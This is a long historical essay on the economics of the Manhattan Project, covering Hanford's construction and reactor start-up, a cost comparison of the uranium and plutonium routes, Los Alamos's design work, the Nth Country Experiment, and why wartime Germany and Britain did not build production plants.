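The Army first planned to build the reactors at Oak Ridge. DuPont's president objected that Knoxville was only 20 miles away, and the enrichment plants were expected to take all the electricity the TVA could spare. The planners looked for a site with about 100 megawatts of power, a large supply of clean water and no town of more than a thousand people within 20 miles of the dangerous area. They chose a stretch of the Columbia River that a high-voltage line from the Grand Coulee Dam already crossed. The government took control of about 670 square miles and moved out some 1,500 residents. The land cost only about $5 million.

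The Manhattan District's volume on Hanford's construction records that the construction camp took precedence over all other work there, because permanent construction could not start until the workers had somewhere to live. At one stage the camp drew so much labor away from the reactor and separation areas that the managers bought prefabricated huts instead. The camp cost $37.6 million, and Richland, the village for the operating staff, cost another $43.7 million.

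The same volume puts the total construction cost at $348.1 million. If that includes the camp, as it seems to, housing and related services took nearly a quarter of the money. The Army's figure covers equipment and housing as well as the factory buildings, and it is within 3% of the $339.7 million listed for Hanford in the "plant" column of *The New World*. The close match supports Wellerstein's guess that "plant" means one-off costs, at least for Hanford.

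DuPont's planners expected to need between 25,000 and 28,000 construction workers, but the number peaked at 45,096 in June 1944. To build this workforce, recruiters interviewed 262,040 people and hired 94,307, including some in Alaska and Canada, where other American war projects were winding down. According to the Manhattan District's historians, turnover and absenteeism in the early stages seriously threatened to delay the job.

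A rough check against the hiring total suggests that the 20% monthly turnover reported for Hanford's builders is about right. The builders worked about 126 million hours, or 486,000 to 540,000 months of work at 54 to 60 hours a week. Nearly everyone hired eventually left, so dividing the hiring total by those months gives an average monthly turnover of 17% to 19%. That includes the final layoffs, so voluntary turnover was somewhat lower.

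Many of these workers were hard to replace. Ord divides the work of making the bomb into "insight", meaning sudden progress by very talented people, and "grind", meaning steady progress that money and less skilled labor can buy. Much of the work at Hanford fits neither description. Nobody would be able to reach the welds once the reactors had run, so applicants for welding jobs had to show fifteen years of work records and then take a test that four out of five failed. According to the construction volume, the average craftsman was not skilled enough to work on the reactors themselves, which were huge but had to be built to unusually fine tolerances.

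Some of the skill did not exist until the workers developed it on site. Each piece of uranium had to be sealed in an aluminum can, a problem that the basic physics of the reactor did not help solve. One leaking can might shut down a reactor. In the summer of 1944, only a few percent of the finished cans were acceptable. By September, after a series of changes on the production line, more than 90% were, just in time to load the B Reactor.

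Excavation for the B Reactor began on 27 August 1943, according to The Columbian's *How a small reactor in Eastern WA became the world's first nuclear*. The reactor was ready thirteen months later. Crews had poured 17,400 cubic yards of concrete for it and its auxiliary buildings and laid 121,000 concrete blocks and bricks.

### The reactor that stopped

Operators started the B Reactor on 26 September 1944. The next day its power fell until it shut down, and some hours later it began to recover by itself.

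Fermi and his colleagues traced the fault to xenon-135, a gas produced by fission that absorbs neutrons very strongly. As xenon built up, too few neutrons were left to keep the chain reaction going and the reactor stopped, an effect engineers call poisoning. With no more fission, the xenon decayed faster than it was replaced, and the reaction could begin again. John Wheeler, a physicist working with DuPont, had warned that something like this might happen, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*. Chien-Shiung Wu and Emilio Segrè had studied radioactive xenon at Berkeley before the United States entered the war, and *Scientific Spirit of Chien-Shiung Wu* (2025) describes how their data helped confirm the diagnosis. X-10 had shown no sign of trouble because the effect is weak at low power.

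The solution was to load more uranium, which gave the reactor extra neutrons. This was possible only because DuPont had built the reactor with 2,004 fuel tubes, about 500 more than the physicists' design required. Some scientists had complained that the company was being too cautious.

Accounts disagree about who deserves credit for the margin. It usually goes to George Graves, assistant to DuPont's technical director Crawford Greenewalt, and Graves's colleagues wrote a poem about his insistence on it. In the Nuclear Museum's *George Graves's Interview*, recorded in 1986 when he was 87, Graves says there is "some mythology" in the story. As he remembered it, the Chicago physicists asked for extra tubes in a late design change, and DuPont then insisted on keeping a 10% safety factor on top. Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up* instead credits another DuPont engineer, Worthington,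 with a margin of one third.

A margin of one third fits the tube count, since 500 extra tubes on about 1,500 is 33%. It also fits Physics Today's report that the reactor settled at steady power with around 1,950 tubes in use. A 10% margin on 1,500 would have given only 1,650. But both accounts could be true if Chicago's late change had already raised the number to about 1,820, since another 10% makes 2,004. In that case the physicists would deserve more of the credit than they usually get.

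Physics Today also suggests that if the spare capacity had not been enough, the United States would probably have had to invade Japan. This seems too strong. Oak Ridge was making the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb regardless, and a reactor without the extra tubes could perhaps have made plutonium slowly at lower power, where there is less xenon. The project would have had fewer bombs in the summer of 1945, and how Japan would have responded is unknown.

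The B Reactor did not reach full power until February 1945, more than four months after it started. The other two reactors, D and F, started with full loads of fuel in December 1944 and February 1945, and according to *Piles of piles* all three first ran together at 250 megawatts on 28 March. A complete theory of xenon poisoning in 1943 might have prevented most of the B Reactor's delay, but it would not have reduced the equipment needed, because DuPont would still have had to install the same tubes.

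### Comparing the two routes

The uranium route cost 2.4 to 3 times as much as the plutonium route, depending on how one assigns the costs of Clinton Laboratories and the Oak Ridge utilities. It also produced fewer bombs, as Ord points out, and the proportional difference in output was at least as large as the difference in cost. Oak Ridge had shipped enough uranium for only one of the four bombs that Brookings counts. The other three, including the test device, must therefore have used plutonium, and Hanford supplied nearly all of it in about six months.

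Dividing the cost of each route's plants by the number of bombs they had supplied therefore gives a cost per bomb seven or eight times as high for uranium as for plutonium. Like any wartime cost per bomb, this figure leaves out the plants' later output, and Oak Ridge's output was growing fast in the second half of 1945. A comparison of long-run costs would probably show a smaller gap.

*Work on the Manhattan Project, Subsequent Events, and Little Known Facts* (2009), a participant's memoir, gives speed as the reason for pursuing the plutonium route despite its difficulties. Chemists had to separate traces of plutonium from hundreds of times as much uranium and from intensely radioactive fission products. The material from the reactors was so dangerous that operators ran the separation plants by remote control, using an early form of closed-circuit television. Chemical separation was easier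 than isotope separation, but it still required some of the largest buildings on the site.

### A project that built only Hanford

If a planner in 1942 had known for certain that plutonium would work, he could have left out the three enrichment plants, the Oak Ridge headquarters and utilities, and the heavy water plants, which were built only in case graphite failed. The table leaves every other line of the accounts to the end of 1945 unchanged. Amounts are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

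| Budget line | Actual project | Plutonium only | Share of plutonium-only total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford | 390.1 | 390.1 | 55.6% |
| Special operating materials | 103.4 | 103.4 | 14.7% |
| Los Alamos | 74.1 | 74.1 | 10.6% |
| Research and development | 69.7 | 69.7 | 9.9% |
| Government overhead | 37.3 | 37.3 | 5.3% |
| Clinton Laboratories | 26.9 | 26.9 | 3.8% |
| K-25, Y-12 and S-50 | 1,005.5 | – | – |
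| Oak Ridge headquarters and utilities | 156.0 | – | – |
| Heavy water plants | 26.8 | – | – |
| **Total** | **1,889.6** | **701.4** | **100%** |

A plutonium-only project would have cost 37% of the actual one. A planner who knew that the plutonium route would work could have saved $1,188 million. That is about seven times what the project spent on Los Alamos, Clinton Laboratories and other research combined, and more than twice what the planner could have saved by knowing that K-25 would work.

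This estimate could be too low or too high. It leaves out the Oak Ridge utilities, some of which Clinton Laboratories used. Adding back all the utilities, and the heavy water plants too, raises the total to $884 million, still only 47% of the actual cost. But the estimate also includes some research and materials that served only the enrichment plants, and more administration than a smaller project would have needed.

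It would have made the bomb affordable to more countries. For a country with a tenth of America's output, the cost in the peak year would have fallen from about 4% of GDP to about 1.5%, assuming the same timing.

Most of the remaining money would still have gone to industry. Hanford alone would have accounted for more than half of the smaller total, and Hanford and the special operating materials together for 70%. Research, including both laboratories, would have risen from 9% of spending to 24%, but only because the total was smaller. The time saved would also have been modest. The plutonium bomb was ready for testing in July 1945 with all the other plants under way, so dropping them would have brought that date forward only if Hanford or Los Alamos could have made good use of the people and materials released.

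Nobody could have known this in 1942, when chemists had seen plutonium only in minute amounts. The evidence came from building the plants. By the end of 1944, according to the monthly accounts, the project had spent about $1.3 billion, roughly two thirds of what it would spend by the end of 1945, and Los Alamos had yet to receive any plutonium from Hanford. The test in July 1945 confirmed that the plutonium bomb worked. Building plants for both routes was sensible without that knowledge, and much of the $1,188 million is best seen as insurance against one of them failing.

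Ord suggests that if the Americans had foreseen only that plutonium would not work in a gun-type bomb, they might well have given up on it, although the plutonium work eventually succeeded. On the same accounts, a project without Hanford, Clinton Laboratories and the heavy water plants would have cost about $1,446 million, or 23% less, but would have produced only one bomb by the middle of July and no second one before September.

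A plutonium-only project would also have had no fallback in 1944, when plutonium from X-10 proved harder to use in a bomb than expected. By then Hanford had tens of thousands of builders at work, and Los Alamos had no proven bomb design that could use Hanford's plutonium.

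## Los Alamos: the price of designing the bomb

Los Alamos turned fissile material from Oak Ridge and Hanford into weapons that a bomber could carry. By the end of 1945 the laboratory had cost $74.1 million, less than a fifth as much as Hanford. The accounts list about half of that, $37.2 million, as plant. This is a lot for a research laboratory, but the Army had put it in the desert and presumably had to build most of what the staff needed, including their houses.

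This money paid for two bomb designs, one for uranium and one for plutonium, and the test in New Mexico. Much of the work was engineering. By March 1944 a group under Deke Parsons, who ran the laboratory's ordnance work, had developed two bomb models with the Army Air Force and begun testing them with B-29s. Late that year the laboratory began to move from research to development and bomb production, according to the Department of Energy's *Final Bomb Design*.

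Nobody took a careful census of the project's scientists. Ord reports an Atomic Heritage Foundation estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 nationwide, with a third to a half at Los Alamos. That would put 2,000 to 5,000 scientists at the laboratory, but the Army's employment chart shows at most a couple of thousand contractor employees there, in all kinds of jobs. The chart leaves out soldiers, some of whom may have been scientists. Even so, the top of the range looks too high, unless the estimate includes technicians or everyone who ever worked there.

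### Implosion and the reorganization of 1944

At first the designers concentrated on a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of fissile material at another. The alternative was implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the material inward. Parsons gave implosion a low priority because the gun seemed so simple and practical, according to a Department of Energy history page. Seth Neddermeyer ran the early implosion tests in relative obscurity, with disappointing results. Then the mathematician John von Neumann visited late in 1943 and argued that implosion could work much better than the tests suggested, and with less fissile material. Oppenheimer was enthusiastic and assigned George Kistiakowsky, Parsons's deputy, to perfect it.

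In the summer of 1944 implosion became the only way to use plutonium. Seaborg had warned that some of the plutonium-239 in a reactor would absorb a neutron and become plutonium-240, which can start the chain reaction too early. In a gun-type bomb, the plutonium would then fizzle before the two pieces came together. Measurements on plutonium from the X-10 reactor confirmed the problem, and the chemists had no practical way to remove the plutonium-240. On 17 July the laboratory stopped work on the plutonium gun.

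Hanford and Clinton Laboratories cost $417 million by the end of 1945, more than five times as much as Los Alamos. The value of almost all that spending came to depend on implosion, which looked unlikely to work. Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around it the same month. Robert Bacher took over a division that experimented with implosion and designed the bomb, and Kistiakowsky led another that worked on the explosives. Hans Bethe continued to lead the theorists, while Parsons concentrated on overall construction and delivery.

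Groves also had to revise his schedule. On 7 August 1944 he told General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, to expect a uranium gun-type bomb by 1 August 1945 and one or two more by the end of the year. He promised implosion weapons in the second quarter of 1945, but only if the experiments went well. Both forecasts were quite accurate. Oak Ridge delivered somewhat more uranium than Groves had promised, and the implosion test took place on 16 July, about two weeks after the second quarter ended.

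Ord thinks implosion probably would not have been ready in time without von Neumann, Kistiakowsky and the physicist Edward Teller. Nobody can test this, and other people might have found the same solutions. But von Neumann's contribution began with a suggestion he made on a visit, which would have added almost nothing to any budget.

### Why a small budget share can be misleading

Ord says the factories needed mostly "grind" while implosion needed "insight", although he adds that the two lie on a continuum. The main objection to judging the importance of science by its share of the budget is that scientists were cheap to hire but scarce, and radar and other war projects also needed them. The United States had as many as it did partly because it had funded universities well for years, and partly because Hitler had driven Jewish scientists out of Europe. No government could have trained or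 attracted many more in the six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the bomb.

The objection is that nothing else could do the scientists' work and that their pay was well below what they were worth to the project. To illustrate the first claim, suppose a weapons program buys 96 units of factory work and 4 units of design work for $1 million each, so that design is 4% of the cost, and its output is 100. The table shows what happens if design work changes while factory work stays at 96 units.

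| Design work (units) | Total spending ($ million) | Output if design and factory work are interchangeable | Output if they are partly interchangeable | Output if neither can replace the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 104 | 104 | 103 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 98 | 98 | 97 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 96.4 | 96 | 91 | 10 |
| 0 | 96 | 96 | 0 | 0 |

The "partly interchangeable" figures come from the Cobb–Douglas function, a standard economic formula that raises each input to the power of its cost share. With factory work fixed, output is 100 × (D ÷ 4)^0.04, where D is the amount of design work. Halving the design work reduces output by about 3%, so the budget share is a fair guide to the effect of small changes. If neither input can replace the other, halving the design work halves output but cuts spending by only 2%, and with no design work the program spends $96 million and produces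 no weapons.

Likewise, if design work and factories cannot replace each other, doubling the design work adds nothing, because the factories cannot supply more material. Oppenheimer made both points to Congress in 1945. Just before his remark about a project with only scientists, he said: "If it had not been for scientists, there would have been no atomic bomb." He also said that he deplored his colleagues' tendency, and his own, to pretend that they had done the job with their own hands. Wellerstein also cites the physicist Niels Bohr, who reportedly told Teller at Los Alamos that the Americans had turned the whole country into a factory, as Bohr had said they would have to.

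In Ord's diagram of the steps to a bomb, some steps are necessary and others are alternatives, of which a country needs only one. Every route requires a bomb design. K-25, the project's most expensive plant, took 27% of the money but was only one of several ways to get fissile material. The project could have produced a bomb without it, though perhaps later.

But a bomb could be built without implosion, the hardest part of the design work. The gun-type bomb was comparatively easy to design and worked with uranium. Only plutonium required implosion, but it was the cheaper material to make. A plutonium-only project would have cost about $745 million less than a uranium-only one, a saving of about ten times the cost of Los Alamos. A country with enough scientific talent to master implosion could have built a bomb with far less industry, although it would still have needed something like Hanford.

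Better design could also get more bombs out of the same factories. After the July test, Oppenheimer suggested to Groves that the laboratory rework the uranium in the gun-type bomb into several implosion bombs, as Wellerstein mentions in a comment under his article on costs. Groves refused because the change would take time and he wanted the bomb delivered as soon as possible. Even two bombs from that uranium would have doubled the number Oak Ridge's output could supply. To match that with the gun-type design by the same date, the Army would have needed roughly twice the enrichment capacity.

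Research at Los Alamos could reduce the fissile material needed for each bomb and make a cheaper material usable, but it could not remove the need for the material or for plants to make it. The assumption that design and factory work cannot replace each other is therefore too strict.

The second claim, that the scientists were worth much more than they cost, is harder to measure. As a rough test, suppose that all the scientific work was worth ten times what the project paid for it. Science took 9% of spending on the broadest count, so its share would rise to only about 50%. The factor of ten is arbitrary, and it is generous because it also multiplies the cost of the laboratories' buildings and equipment.

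Inventions are another measure of the thinking that went into the project. Wellerstein found that by the end of 1946 its patent officers had recorded 5,600 inventions in 493 subject classes, covering everything from raw ore to the bomb. They had filed 1,250 secret patent applications, equal to about 1.5% of all applications filed in the United States in 1946. That percentage overstates the project's share because it compares several years of project filings with one year of national filings. The range of subjects suggests that much of the project's inventing was done outside Los Alamos, in the factories and the firms that equipped them.

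### The Smyth Report and the public's view of the bomb

Henry Smyth's official report, usually called the Smyth Report, gave the public its first detailed account of the project. The Army released it on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves commissioned it because he expected scientists to leave after the war and take their knowledge with them. According to Ord, he wanted a clear line between what they could and could not discuss, so that the government could prosecute anyone who revealed secrets the report had left out.

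In Wellerstein's view, these secrecy rules tilted public memory toward physics. They explain less well why Los Alamos became more famous than Oak Ridge. Under the rules, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* included whole chapters on gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation, both used at Oak Ridge, but left out implosion, Los Alamos's greatest technical achievement. In the chapter on Los Alamos, Smyth warned readers that security prevented him from discussing many of the most important phases of the work.

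Wellerstein's other reasons probably explain more of the laboratory's fame. He points to the appeal of stories about brilliant people, and suggests that the bomb quickly came to symbolize both modern science as a whole and the ruin that knowledge could bring.

The first release also contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, the effect that had stopped the B Reactor, and the censors cut that sentence from the second. Ord reports that Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and that the omission alerted them to the problem's importance.

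### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, tried to find out how many people it would take to repeat the design work. It asked a few young physicists to design a bomb without using any secret information. The Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) dates the exercise from May 1964 to April 1967. "Nth country" was the analysts' term for whichever state might get nuclear weapons next.

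David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work half-time, and Robert Selden joined them full-time in the spring of 1965. Pipkorn left in 1966 to join the laboratory's regular staff. All three had received their doctorates in 1964. Pipkorn had worked on solids and Selden on liquid helium. Dobson's field was beta decay (a form of radioactivity) and the magnetism of atomic nuclei, so the Nuclear Museum is not quite right to say that all three had little or no experience with nuclear physics. None of them had training in several subjects that weapon designers rely on.

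*Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) sets out the rules, although the government still withholds most of the report. The physicists had to produce a credible design with a "militarily significant" yield, and their instructions said that a few such weapons should significantly affect a small nation's foreign relations. They could read anything unclassified and ask the laboratory's staff for calculations and experiments, which also had to rely on openly published techniques. The staff were not supposed to volunteer information. James Frank, a Livermore weapons designer who edited the reports, compared them to a New Englander who tells a tourist that the road does go to Boston but not that the tourist is driving the wrong way. The physicists and the committee that supervised them communicated only in writing, so that facial expressions could not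 give anything away.

The committee told the physicists that their imaginary country could afford only one fissile material. They chose plutonium and implosion, although they thought they could have finished a uranium gun-type design much sooner. The physicists expected implosion to have more potential for future development and found it a more appealing problem, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research institute that published the declassified records. Two of the laboratory's reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, called this a logical choice for a scientist but noted that a government might care more about quick results.

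The physicists had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and submitted the final one in December 1966. The work took about three person-years, almost half of it spent on the final report and other documentation. Los Alamos had employed up to a couple of thousand people at once, so the physicists' work was roughly a thousandth of its effort. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Los Alamos also ran experiments, produced the weapons and tested one. The three person-years also exclude the time of the Livermore staff who did calculations for the physicists.

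Nobody built or exploded the device. The laboratory's test group told the physicists to assume that a test had taken place, and gave them the hypothetical results in April 1967. The committee held a small party for them, with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club". According to the National Security Archive, Dobson recalled decades later that they did not learn whether the design would work until after their last briefing at Livermore, when Frank said it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The 1969 report is more likely to be right about when they learned the result, because it was written soon after the events.

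The experiment is good evidence that by the 1960s a very small team could repeat the design work on paper, but weaker evidence that ordinary physicists could. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because the laboratory was selective and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Wellerstein's *Weekly Document 8* (2012) raises a different doubt. His hunch was that the result might have been different with three more experienced physicists who knew some engineering and chemistry. Outsiders cannot settle the question, because the government has not released the design or the details of the laboratory's evaluation.

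The three physicists also had two advantages over Los Alamos, which they acknowledged in their report. They could use scientific work published since 1945, and they knew that a bomb was possible. Ord considers the bomb's feasibility one of the most important secrets of the war, although it was a single piece of information. Without it, a government risked spending heavily and getting nothing, as in an auction where losing bidders must also pay, and this risk made governments reluctant to commit themselves. The effort of three people in the 1960s is therefore a poor guide to how many would have been enough in 1943.

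The exercise also did not test practical skill. Dobson and colleagues record that the laboratory ruled out engineering and fabrication problems to concentrate on the design. Frank said in the introduction to their briefing that even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that most technical people thought it much harder to pass on knowledge and understanding. The National Security Archive takes him to mean what scholars now call tacit knowledge, the skill gained by doing the work. The physicists believed that their design was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without testing. Thermonuclear weapons also use fusion and are much more powerful.

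The largest omission was the production of fissile material, which the laboratory deliberately left out. Dobson and colleagues call this the first major technical problem and design the second. *Weekly Document 8* likewise objects to headlines saying the physicists had "built" a bomb, since they produced no material, made no parts and assembled nothing.

An appendix to the laboratory's summary report estimated what the three physicists' country would have had to spend, with plutonium production as the major expense. According to the National Security Archive, the estimate was $60 million for a reactor and processing plants, plus about $10 million a year to run them. This was much cheaper than Hanford, where plant costs came to about $113 million for each of the three reactors, in wartime dollars that bought more than 1960s dollars. But Hanford's figure includes housing and the cost of wartime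 haste. The new plant would have needed several hundred workers, so running it for one year would have taken roughly a hundred times as much labor as the physicists had put into the design.

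## Germany: nuclear science without plants

The Livermore physicists designed a bomb for an imaginary country that had no fissile material. Wartime Germany was in nearly the same position. It had good nuclear physicists but never built a plant to make the material. Germany also started early. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938. *Piles of piles* recounts how two groups of scientists separately alerted the government in April 1939. One group's approach led to a conference on 29 April, which recommended securing all the uranium in Germany and banning its export. The other group wrote to the War Office that nuclear physics could lead to very powerful explosives.

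When war broke out in September, the German Army took over the work and brought in Werner Heisenberg, one of the leading physicists of the century, to develop the theory of chain reactions. The first American uranium committee did not meet until 21 October, and it had $6,000 to spend.

### How small the effort was

The German program was at its largest in 1942, with about 70 scientists, some 40 of whom spent more than half their time on fission. Its budget was about 8 million reichsmarks, or roughly $2 million. At the official prewar exchange rate it was a little over $3 million, but the difference barely affects the comparison. The American figures in the table run to the end of 1945, except for the number of scientists, which is a rough estimate for the whole project.

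| | Germany | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | about $2 million | $1,890 million | about 1 to 945 |
| Spending on science, broadest count | at most $2 million | $171 million | at least 1 to 85 |
| Scientists | about 70 | 6,000 to 10,000 | 1 to 86, up to 1 to 143 |
| Production sites for fissile material | none | K-25, Y-12, S-50 and Hanford | – |

Germany was therefore short of science as well as factories. It spent less on fission in the whole war than the United States spent before its Army took charge, which Ord puts at $15 million.

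Raw material was not the main obstacle. A German company refined uranium on an industrial scale at Oranienburg, north of Berlin. Albert Speer, the munitions minister, later wrote that in 1943 he released about 1,200 tonnes of uranium for ammunition. If he remembered correctly, that was more than twice the roughly 500 tonnes the American plutonium program used.

### The decisions of 1942

By late 1941 the invasion of the Soviet Union was straining the German economy. On 5 December Erich Schumann, who oversaw the Army's research, told the institutes that uranium work was justified only if it was certain to have an application "in the foreseeable future". Eleven days later the Army decided to cut funding for the work and hand control of it to the civilian Reich Research Council.

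Heisenberg and several colleagues met Speer in early June 1942. Heisenberg described the military possibilities of fission but said Germany could not produce a bomb, because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer approved only a few construction projects, including a bunker in Berlin for a large experimental reactor.

The American government had received a similar forecast. In November 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences estimated that an all-out effort could produce bombs in three or four years, for $80 million to $130 million. Heisenberg recalled that German physicists had expected in 1939 to need at least five years, and Speer later gave 1947 as the earliest possible date for a German bomb. The forecasts differed by only a year or two, but the German Army wanted weapons that could affect the war soon. Roosevelt was willing to wait, and American industry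 was safe from bombing.

*Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Gottstein, 2016) defends Heisenberg's advice. Gottstein says that by 1941 Heisenberg had concluded that a bomb was possible in principle but beyond Germany's means during the war, and probably beyond its enemies' means too. Gottstein worked at Heisenberg's institute for twenty years and relies partly on what Heisenberg told him, so he is not a neutral witness. But the advice is consistent with Speer's decision, and Heisenberg was wrong only about what Germany's enemies could build during the war.

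The historian Mark Walker writes that legends about the project are still influential. The best known is that the physicists withheld the bomb from Hitler on moral grounds. *Piles of piles* treats this as a self-serving story the physicists developed after hearing about Hiroshima. Even Gottstein, who is far more sympathetic, says that neither moral scruples nor sabotage explains the failure.

### The reactor work up to 1945

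In the spring of 1942, German reactor research was about as advanced as American research. That May, a small test pile in Leipzig gave off more neutrons than its source supplied. Heisenberg and his colleague Robert Döpel calculated that about 10 tons of uranium metal and 5 tons of heavy water would sustain a chain reaction. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, does the same job in a reactor as graphite. An explosion destroyed the Leipzig pile on 23 June, a few weeks after the meeting with Speer.

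The Germans never assembled anything like those quantities. Their largest piles used about 1.5 tons of heavy water, while an American research reactor that started up in May 1944 held more than 6 tons. The Berlin bunker took almost two years to complete, while the far larger B Reactor took thirteen months.

Air raids then drove the Berlin group south to Haigerloch, where it rebuilt its last pile in a cave in early 1945. The pile had 664 uranium cubes hanging in heavy water. It did not sustain a chain reaction, and the group estimated that it would have to be 50 percent larger to do so. American troops captured the site on 23 April.

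Ord describes this pile as very close to working, but a later computer simulation by Italian engineers, reported in *Piles of piles*, suggests it was further away. In the simulation, each generation of neutrons was only about 85% as large as the one before, partly because the cubes hung too close together. Tests on surviving German uranium found no enrichment and only natural traces of plutonium, as expected if no German reactor ever ran.

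### The case for scientific error

Wellerstein thinks the German program failed because it never came near industrial production, and that this matters much more than whether Heisenberg fully understood chain reactions. Other writers, including the historian Paul Lawrence Rose, put more weight on Heisenberg's mistakes. Ord describes three errors that could support their view.

The first concerned graphite. In January 1941 Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, measured how far neutrons travel through it before being absorbed. He got about 35 centimeters instead of the correct 50, possibly because his sample contained impurities, and concluded that graphite would not work in a reactor. The program then depended on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly bombed and sabotaged. Late in 1944 the Berlin group put 10 tons of graphite around a pile to reflect neutrons back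 into it and got its best result yet, but nobody seems to have questioned Bothe's measurement even then.

The second error was the arrangement of the uranium. Heisenberg's group used layers, although lumps spread through the heavy water work better. Kurt Diebner, who led a rival Army group, built a pile with separate lumps of uranium oxide in the summer of 1942. *Piles of piles* shows that Ord is therefore wrong to date the first German attempt with lumps to February 1945. Diebner's later piles with metal cubes outperformed the layered ones, yet Heisenberg's group kept to layers until its last experiment. The program had found the better arrangement by 1942, so the error was due more to rivalry than to a lack of insight.

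The third was about the bomb itself. A bomb needs a chain reaction driven by fast neutrons, because with slow ones the material blows apart too early. Ord thinks the Germans never considered a fast-neutron bomb. But the physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who annotated transcripts of the captured scientists' conversations, thinks they knew the general principle and had not seriously investigated the details.

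Allied scientists also made two of these three mistakes. The British rejected graphite after a faulty measurement, until the Americans corrected them. The Americans overlooked the fast-neutron bomb for about two years, until the British told them about it. Germany's errors lasted longer because it had no such partner and its own groups competed for uranium and heavy water. *Why Hitler Did Not Have Atomic Bombs* describes the German effort in a section heading as "a half-hearted project under weak leadership".

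### Whether better science would have brought the plants

Scientific error could still explain why Germany built no factories, if it was the reason the government did not want them. The most important estimate was how much uranium-235 a bomb needs, since that determines the size of the plant. In an article quoted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist who worked on the bomb in Britain, says the Germans never made this estimate carefully and so tended to overestimate both the size of the weapon and the difficulty of making it.

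The evidence comes largely from secret recordings the British made in 1945 of ten German scientists held at Farm Hall, an English country house. When the scientists heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg suggested that some "dilettante" had bluffed the Americans. He then argued that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235. If he had believed this in 1942, his advice to Speer was sound, because even Oak Ridge, with all its plants, did not ship its first ton of enriched uranium until late 1946.

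But Heisenberg also said at Farm Hall that he had never worked out how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, because he had not believed anyone could obtain it pure. A week later he gave his colleagues a lecture with a much smaller figure. Evidently he could do the calculation and had neglected it because he thought the industrial task was hopeless. On this evidence, pessimism about industry caused the gap in the science at least as much as the gap caused the pessimism.

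Farm Hall is imperfect evidence. Gottstein discusses Heisenberg's contradictory statements about the quantity, so the ton may not have been his view in 1942. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) adds that the German scientists had not shared what they knew, so one man's surprise is weak evidence of what the others knew.

If Heisenberg had given Speer the right figure in June 1942 and Speer had ordered a full program, Germany would have started in the same month that Roosevelt approved the full-scale, Army-run American program. The test in New Mexico came 37 months later. At the same pace, Germany would have tested its first bomb in July 1945, about two months after it surrendered. Germany would probably have been slower, because its plants would have been within range of Allied bombers. In March 1945, 612 American bombers wrecked the uranium refinery at Oranienburg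 in one raid, and a building the size of K-25 would have been an easier target.

*How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) applies the Manhattan Project's costs, staffing and resources to Germany and concludes that Germany lacked the technical and economic means to build a uranium bomb. This does not settle whether it could have built one from plutonium, the cheaper material.

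Bothe's error probably did the most damage on the plutonium route. Diebner's 1942 pile already contained about 25 tons of uranium oxide, more than half as much uranium material as Chicago Pile-1. With enough pure graphite, Germany might have had a working reactor in 1942 or 1943, which would have been much more persuasive to Speer than a calculation. Germany did fund another unproven weapon, the V-2 rocket, in the same years.

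Even if Germany had built a reactor on the scale of Chicago's, nearly all the industrial work would have remained. Hanford cost almost 200 times Germany's entire nuclear budget and needed 45,000 builders at its peak. Germany could probably have afforded a plutonium-only project. In an economy a third the size of America's, roughly the size of wartime Germany's, it would have cost about 0.45% of GDP in its peak year. Finding the builders, materials and electricity, and protecting the site from air attack, would have been much harder.

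Accounts also differ on how seriously the Germans took plutonium. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, say that the Germans did no work on it at all. Ord reports that they worked out its potential in July 1940 and looked for it in the laboratory, but had no neutron source strong enough to make a detectable amount. Either way, they never had a program to produce it.

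Better science would have helped Germany most if it had come earlier. A correct estimate in early 1940, when Germany was winning and few bombs were falling on it, would have left two more years to build. The strongest scientific explanation therefore depends on what the Army would have done with such an estimate then, and Britain's experience gives some idea of how much an estimate alone could achieve.

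### Britain: the right physics in someone else's factories

Peierls and the Austrian-born physicist Otto Frisch, both Jewish refugees, made that estimate in Birmingham in early 1940. They calculated that a bomb would need only a very small amount of nearly pure uranium-235, and the British government set up the MAUD Committee to investigate. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms. The Hiroshima bomb used several times as much, but Ord considers the estimate close enough for planning and notes that the bomb would have worked with less.

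Britain had worked out the physics correctly a year before Speer's decision but did not build the plants. According to Nagamiya (2026) in *The Atomic Bomb*, German bombing and a shortage of money made large enrichment plants impractical in Britain, so the British came to rely on American industry.

Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, filed away his copy of the report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and took the findings directly to Ernest Lawrence. Vannevar Bush, who had received the report through his London office, described it to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb could be made and how much it would cost.

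The MAUD Committee was much less accurate about the price. It expected a plant producing ten bombs a year to cost $20 million, and Ord calculates that the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times as much. Part of the difference is that the American plants were bigger. Oak Ridge shipped about 839 kilograms of enriched uranium in 1946, while the committee had assumed 100 kilograms a year. Per kilogram of yearly output, the American plants cost about five times the committee's estimate.

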